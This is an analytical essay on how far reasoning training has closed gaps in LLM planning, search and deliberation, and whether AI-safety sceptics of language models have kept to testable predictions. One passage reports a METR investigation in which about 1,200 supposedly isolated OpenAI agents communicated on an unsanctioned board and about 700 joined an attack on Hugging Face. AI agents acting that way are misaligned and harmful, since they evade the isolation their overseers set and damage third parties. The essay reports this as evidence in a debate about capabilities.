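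Backtracking of this kind is real search, but it is not systematic. A breadth-first search records every position it has visited, so it never repeats one and can prove that no solution exists, while a chain of thought guarantees neither. In one of Dellibarda Varela's experiments, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on Hanoi together and often moved back and forth endlessly between the same positions. The weakness also appears in the planning results for Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a warehouse and a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, fewer than any of the three planners.

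### Deliberation

Reasoning models generate more reasoning tokens on harder problems. o1-preview used more tokens on Mystery Blocksworld problems with longer solutions, but the number levelled off, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

However, these models do not always adjust the length of their reasoning to suit the problem. In the Apple tests, they kept looking for alternatives after solving easy puzzles. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini. The puzzles had solutions and the models still gave answers, so this was unlike a person sensibly giving up on a hopeless puzzle.

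ARC-AGI-2, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, resists memorisation. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 95.0% for its new model, though this is the company's own figure.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness (the software that connects the model to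 the games) and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, but the higher score shows that Astra could nearly always work out the games when the software helped it manage a long history. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures deliberation over much longer tasks, mostly in software. It records how long skilled people take over each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

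1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put h at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. It later cut the values for recent models by up to 20% after finding a problem in its modelling. In May 2026, it reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

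If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to four hours. The horizon therefore does not mean that anyone could rely on the model for 16-hour tasks, or that it can work unsupervised for that long. METR also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few of them are long enough. The models it tests use tools, so the figures describe a model together with its software.

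### How much of this came from reasoning training

The fairest comparisons are between models with the same base. Kambhampati's group guessed that o1-preview was a modified GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If the guess is right, reasoning training and longer thinking raised the score on ordinary Blocksworld from 35.5% to 97.8%, and on the disguised version from zero to 52.8%. DeepSeek-R1 and V3 are known to share a base. In the Apple tests, reasoning models kept their lead on moderately hard puzzles even when ordinary models could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts, but on the MATH-500 benchmark the team found that repeated attempts made up the difference.

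The comparison for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less informative about training because it uses the same model with extended thinking on or off. It shows what the thinking adds to a model that has already had the training.

Later gains are harder to attribute. Corrêa and colleagues credit the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 largely to training for reasoning, but the two models probably differ in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both reasoning models, so the introduction of such training can't by itself explain the rise from 161 to 245 problems. Google could have improved the base model, the data or the reinforcement learning. Developers can also train on puzzles that resemble a well-known benchmark such as ARC-AGI-2, which would raise scores on it more than general ability.

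Software accounts for some of the gains too. The choice of harness alone made a difference of 37 percentage points to Astra's score. METR's horizons doubled about every 89 days from 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. That acceleration is consistent with the arrival of reasoning models, but developers also built better tools for agents and trained heavily on code in the same years.

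Reasoning training, together with the longer thinking it makes useful, therefore probably explains most of the first jump in late 2024. Its share of the progress since then is unknown outside the companies, but may still be large, because a model has to notice and correct its mistakes to use tools well.

Some of the failures in the final column have been documented only in models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may not fail in the same ways.

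| Gap | Before o1 | Now | What still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | GPT-4 solved about a third of ordinary Blocksworld problems and almost none of the disguised ones. | Alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 245 of 360 much harder problems, and 231 with random names. With added software, even GPT-4o comes close to a classical planner. | Finding the shortest plan; some large problems; cost. o1-preview usually failed to recognise unsolvable problems. |
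| Search | GPT-4 could not reliably find its own errors, and revising its answers made them worse. | Alone, reasoning models try approaches, reject them and go back. With Python, o4-mini can run an exhaustive search. | Systematic search without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro trails planners on Sokoban; Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with tightly constrained river crossings. |
| Deliberation | Models could write a chain of thought, but had little training in using a long one. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes. | Models think longer about harder problems. With tools, Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours. Astra scores 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. | Reliability on long tasks. Models tested in 2025 thought too long about easy puzzles and too briefly about the hardest ones. |

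## 2025 to 2026: What LLM sceptics among safety researchers say is still missing

Sceptics can accept all of these results and still regard language models as a dead end. They reply that reasoning models supplied an ingredient everybody already knew about, and that the one they had in mind is still missing. This is convincing only if they described the missing ingredient before o1 came out and can name a result that would prove them wrong. Otherwise they could dismiss any advance as the wrong ingredient. Byrnes and four other safety researchers have written enough in public for outsiders to check whether they meet both conditions.

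### Byrnes on imitation and the cortex

By June 2025 Byrnes had seen o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, but his candidate for the missing ingredient was still the learning algorithm of the human cortex. He thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human writing, which gives them wide abilities quickly but offers no clear way past what people already know. He compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go from scratch. He thinks it takes a lot of work to get such a system to human level, but very little more to get it far beyond.

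He gives language as an example. Children who grow up without a grammatical language to copy will create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but a language model trained on data without grammar would not. A reader objected that groups of untrained networks sharing a simulated world can invent symbols with interpretable meanings, as Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel showed in a 2017 experiment. Those symbols were far simpler than a sign language, so the experiment weakens his example but doesn't refute it.

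Readers also disagreed about where in the brain to look for the missing ingredient. One, who had modelled the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex that help select actions), thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that language models lack the parts underneath, so AGI would be a language model with some additions. Byrnes thinks laboratories already use whatever is helpful in those other parts. He says the missing ingredient is in the cortex, but withholds whatever he thinks he knows about how it works.

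In June 2026 he added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, withdrawing the word "plateau", which he now considers a product of sloppy thinking, but basically standing by the rest. Extending his comparison with chess engines, he wrote that one could say they plateau at 50% on a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

Everyone knows in advance that a chess program will fail the questions about sport in that test, because nobody built it to answer them. People disagree about which tasks language models will fail, and planning is no longer among the failures. Byrnes expects models to keep failing at one task, building a billion-dollar company unaided. A reader asked whether he really expected models to fail at this in 25 years, after training with trillions of times more computation. Another pointed out that most people also need a manager to assign their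 work and keep the larger project on track.

### What the other sceptics name

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. Reinforcement learning would make them reliable tools for some fixed tasks, but would not generalise much beyond areas where answers are easy to check. In Ruthenis's view, models can solve problems whose solutions were in the training data, and problems very similar to those, but cannot stay on target through a long piece of work that no longer resembles anything memorised. Ruthenis guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away and needed only a few more insights, but did not say what they were or whether the omission was deliberate.

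Kaj Sotala reached a similar view by collecting examples of LLM mistakes. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (April 2025), he describes giving several models a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three board and asking for the shortest solution, which takes 15 moves. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution, described in its answer as carefully optimised. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, pieces vanished from the board and reappeared. But when Sotala began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution.

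Claude therefore had the knowledge and failed to apply it. Sotala found the same failure in fiction Claude wrote, in which federal agents posed as health inspectors to enter a hospital they had legal authority to search. He thinks models follow a familiar pattern without analysing the specific problem. He withheld nothing, although he expected that laboratories might fix these particular failures after reading about them.

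Rafael Harth's argument is the most relevant to the question of silence about missing ingredients. In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (February 2025), he divides human thought between a generator, which produces ideas unconsciously, and an assessor, which examines them deliberately. He believes language models have only the generator and therefore struggle with sequential reasoning, where each step depends on the one before and one bad step spoils the rest.

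He illustrates this with a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. Four adjacent cards must each have two neighbours whose numbers match each other, and the other three must not. One answer is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed immediately and was wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out its reasoning but was usually still wrong. By 2025, o3 and DeepSeek's models were checking their conclusions and starting again when a check failed.

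Harth wrote that he no longer considered the subject an infohazard because of this progress. Two years earlier, a focus on sequential reasoning had not seemed obvious to him, but by 2025 laboratories were clearly working on it. His is the clearest known case of a safety researcher keeping quiet about something that reasoning models later supplied. However, he describes withholding a diagnosis and does not claim to have had a training method. Developers did not need to hear the diagnosis from Harth, because Bengio had made much the same one in a keynote in 2019.

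Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another safety researcher, thinks that models lack the ability to form new concepts. He means understanding something well enough to find fresh examples of it, revise one's idea of it as new facts emerge, and see what follows. He admits he can't define this precisely. Asked in 2023 what would change his mind, he said he would think the end was substantially nearer if a model produced new concepts of about the same quality and at about the same rate as a human scientist, in a field that needed them.

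### How the tests stand

The sceptics' tests differ greatly in how soon they could give an answer.

| Sceptic | Result that would count against the view | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A language model founds a company and takes it to $1 billion a year unaided | No known case |
| Ruthenis | Mathematics is "solved" | Arguably close; Ruthenis did not define it |
| Sotala | Scaling again improves generalisation at its earlier rate | Large gains, but their cause is disputed |
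| Harth | Models go from about 4 dependent steps to about 1,000 in two years | No agreed way to count steps |
| Benson-Tilsen | New concepts of a human scientist's quality and frequency | No known case |

Byrnes's test is clear but gives no warning, since a model that passed it would already be AGI by his definition. Harth said he had pulled his numbers out of a hat. A critic commenting on *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* asked him for concrete tasks that models would stay bad at, and pointed out that models had made huge progress on serial reasoning in the previous year. Harth agreed about the progress but thought AGI would still take around 15 years at that rate.

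Sotala said in advance that models passing his own tests would not change his mind, because developers can train a model on any particular failure. That concern is fair, since published puzzles soon become training material, but it leaves him relying on an overall impression of how well models generalise. ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, is a better test of his claim, and models improved greatly on it within six months. After readers argued with him, Sotala also lowered from 70% to at most 30% his probability that reasoning models leave the overall picture unchanged.

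Ruthenis's condition has come closest to being met. *A Bear Case* predicts that longer chains of thought will probably not solve mathematics, and warns that if they do, the rest of the forecast might be invalid. Ruthenis also expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2025. Models did not beat its hardest tier, added that July, until September 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, compared with about 5% for the best model when the tier was launched.

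Models have begun to do research in mathematics, which goes beyond solving problems with known answers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have proofs that a computer can check, and the company warned that the others could contain errors.

Sceptics discussing AI mathematics in 2026 responded to such results by saying that everything so far had been "conceptually stale". One of them argued that even experts need weeks or months to absorb a great mathematician's new work, because they have to learn new ways of thinking, whereas an expert with the right background can see at once what a language model did in a proof. This distinction is fair, and it can be tested by asking experts. But it is narrower than "if math is solved", and the October manuscripts are too recent for anyone to have judged them all by it.

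### Whether the sceptics moved the target

Byrnes proposed his missing ingredient before o1. He began publishing a series on brain-like AGI in January 2022, and his 2023 post already suggested that the ingredient lay outside deep neural networks. In the comments on that post, he named the lack of reinforcement learning, which developers later added, as one of many deficiencies. Since o1, he has continued to say the ingredient is missing but has dropped a prediction about how progress would unfold.

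Ruthenis's record is more mixed. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (December 2023), Ruthenis argued that language models were not "AGI-complete". They could not plot in secret, or weigh the effects of different actions and search repeatedly for the ones that best served a goal. Ruthenis also argued that they would never invent whole new scientific fields, and that making them a thousand times larger would not turn them into agents if the training setup stayed the same.

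Ruthenis still makes the claim about new fields, but the claims about search and plotting have held up poorly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Ruthenis could reply that reinforcement learning changed the training setup, a change the 2023 argument explicitly excluded. But *A Bear Case* counts that training among the methods that will not lead to AGI. A critic of the 2023 essay had foreseen the weakness, suggesting that a model unable to plan silently might still become powerful by planning in written language.

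The charge fits Harth best. By his own account, sequential reasoning was the bottleneck, and laboratories then made progress on it. He responded by dividing sequential reasoning into three kinds.

1. Sequential reasoning in general, such as the card puzzle.
2. Reasoning whose correctness is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction.
3. Deriving a new concept, such as "dietary fibre", which groups many different molecules in a useful way.

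He thinks models can do a little of the first, are worse at the second, and worse still at the third, which long research projects depend on. The idea for this division came from Byrnes. It may well be right, but Harth had published nothing on it before o1, so nobody can tell whether he would have drawn the line in the same place then. Because he kept his ideas secret, the only evidence in his favour is a GPT-4 transcript dated April 2023, which at least shows that he was testing for the first kind by then.

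Sotala wrote his list after o1 was released, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. Benson-Tilsen set his standard in 2023 and has kept to it, though he now thinks it plausible that models will form some new concepts in an impoverished way.

### Greenblatt's objection: a weak version would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that even if Byrnes is right about the cortex, the algorithm would not arrive all at once. Developers would first have an inefficient version, which they would run on very large clusters and combine with language models, so its effects would blend into existing trends. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on much more powerful hardware more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

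He does not think that a simple core implies quick development. One could explain the core of a modern language model in a guide of about 30 pages, and it still took many years of work to get from there to today's systems. He also questions how little it takes to pass human level. If each tenfold increase in computation raises performance by s standard deviations on the scale of human ability, then gaining g standard deviations requires

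10^(g/s)

times as much computation. Greenblatt puts a skilled Go player about 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above, so g is 5.5. From AlphaGo Zero's training he estimates that s was between 2 and 4 and that the whole climb took 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI systems that are level with top human experts, he expects s to be about 1.2. If that rate held over the same distance, the multiple would be about 38,000. A hobbyist might find 30 gaming GPUs, but 38,000 would fill a large data centre, which governments could notice.

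Another reader doubted that one gaming GPU could hold such a system. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would take up 100 terabytes, the memory of about 3,000 of the largest gaming GPUs. Byrnes had guessed in 2023 that the brain's memory capacity is no greater than one GPU's, and was almost certain that it is less than that of 1,000 GPUs. The two estimates differ mainly because the reader treats every connection as a parameter.

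Byrnes replied that a weak version would go unnoticed because language models can already do so much, and that by the time it could do anything they couldn't, it would be almost finished. He also doubts that developers could speed it up by mixing in imitation. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means. Byrnes thinks a module that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would hinder her learning.

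One participant pointed out that evolution built the brain through small changes that were mostly useful in themselves, which suggests that parts of the algorithm would be useful too. Someone replied that inventors also developed the steam engine gradually, but a person copying a finished one piece by piece might see nothing move until the last piece was in place. Silence matters more if the steam engine is the better comparison, because nothing would work without the last piece, and a researcher who withheld it could delay AGI by years. If every piece helps a little, withholding one delays the field only a little.

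### Alexander's objection: laboratories would try what they already have

Scott Alexander's argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) is meant to apply even if the sceptics are right about language models. He arranges AI methods in a family tree and asks how far back AGI would branch off from today's chatbots. If it branches off at the transformer, his rule of thumb gives a wait of about nine years, as described above. If it branches off at modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the wait is about sixteen years, with a one-in-four chance of a breakthrough within five years. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to repeat.

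For Byrnes, however, the branch may lie further back. If the cortex works differently from deep learning altogether, one might count from 1967, Alexander's date for the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers. Alexander's rule then gives an expected wait of 59 years, with a one-in-four chance of a breakthrough within about 20. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that his paradigm would arrive in 5 to 25 years, which is sooner than the rule would suggest.

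Alexander expects the search through existing proposals to take only "a few months of confusion". The proposal behind reasoning models did already exist, but laboratories took 30 months to make it work. They were not stuck at the time, and might have moved faster if they had been. On the other hand, the method suited the models they were already training, and a cortex-like algorithm might not.

The success of language models may also have left laboratories with fewer developed alternatives. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has claimed that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because it led companies to stop publishing frontier research and drew nearly everyone into work on language models. If he is right, commercial secrecy and the rush into language models have delayed AGI far more than any safety researcher's silence has.

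### Continual learning

Several sceptics' complaints involve continual learning, the lasting acquisition of new knowledge and skills while a system is in use. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it works out during a conversation exists only as text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Harth doubts that this is enough for a model to absorb a new concept it has come up with.

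Byrnes considers the ability to find out what one doesn't know the essence of general intelligence. A person who opens a restaurant learns the job by doing it. He expects that developers who wanted a language model to run one would collect emails and files from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A critic thought the difference between learning on the job and preparing in advance unimportant, so long as AI systems could eventually do the preparation themselves, quickly and cheaply. Byrnes replied that such preparation is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data do not exist. He adds that continual learning would make safety testing less reliable, since a system might fail a dangerous task during the test and work out how to do it later.

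Other participants think laboratories do not need a new algorithm. A model could record what it discovered, turn the record into training examples and train its successor on them. This would be clumsy and would use far more computation than a person needs, but laboratories might be able to pay for it. One participant who used to believe in the obstacle changed his mind because powerful new concepts are rare and people also take weeks or months to absorb them.

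Researchers have worked openly on the underlying problem for decades. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network taught one set of sums and then another quickly forgot the first, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published a partial remedy, elastic weight consolidation. A network that has learned task A and is now learning task B minimises

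L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_B is its error on task B, θ*ᵢ is the value of parameter i after task A, Fᵢ measures how much that parameter mattered for task A, and λ sets the balance between old and new. The network can change unimportant parameters freely but pays a penalty for changing important ones.

Recent work pursues the same goal in language models. *Titans* (2024), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, describes a memory module that keeps adjusting its own parameters while the model reads, and changes most when the text is surprising. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to rewrite new information as training examples for itself, and rewarded it according to how well it performed after learning from them. The model still tended to forget earlier material as updates accumulated.

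Companies have also released simpler substitutes. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, probably by searching and summarising them. A programmer commenting on *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* had turned off ChatGPT's memory, fearing that one misunderstanding would contaminate every later conversation.

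Another commenter there had written about memory in language model agents two years earlier, but was unsure how hard to push the point, fearing it would speed up capabilities research. By 2025 many developers were obviously working on it. Like Harth, the commenter stopped holding back once laboratories were openly interested. Safety researchers now protect nothing by keeping quiet about the need for continual learning, because the diagnosis and several candidate methods have been published. Only an unpublished method that works much better would still be worth concealing, and a well-funded field is now looking for one.

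### What remains untested

Nobody has built the algorithm Byrnes has in mind, so his central claim has never been tested. Language models could make the claim less relevant by reaching AGI without the algorithm, but their progress cannot rule out that such an algorithm exists and would be far more efficient. Byrnes's forecast of a sudden leap and Greenblatt's forecast of gradual progress are also untested.

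The claims about hard-to-check work have been only partly tested. Most of the best evidence for language models comes from mathematics, programming, puzzles and games, where a program can score the result. Sotala noticed no clear benefit from extended thinking when he wrote fiction with Claude in 2025, and Ruthenis expects such limits to last. METR's time horizons have grown much longer since then, but Ruthenis objected in 2025 that METR's tasks are unrealistically tidy, so the easiest approach is also the correct one.

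Benson-Tilsen proposed a direct test of concept formation. Developers would remove every trace of angular momentum, the physical quantity that keeps a spinning top upright, from a model's training data. They would then give the trained model examples and time to think, and see whether it could answer questions about the missing idea. He later called the proposal confused. Physicists had worked out angular momentum long before they had the cross product, the operation textbooks now use to define it, and he could not say whether developers should remove the cross product too. If they left it in, they might give the model most of the answer, and he would not be very surprised if a future reasoning model succeeded.
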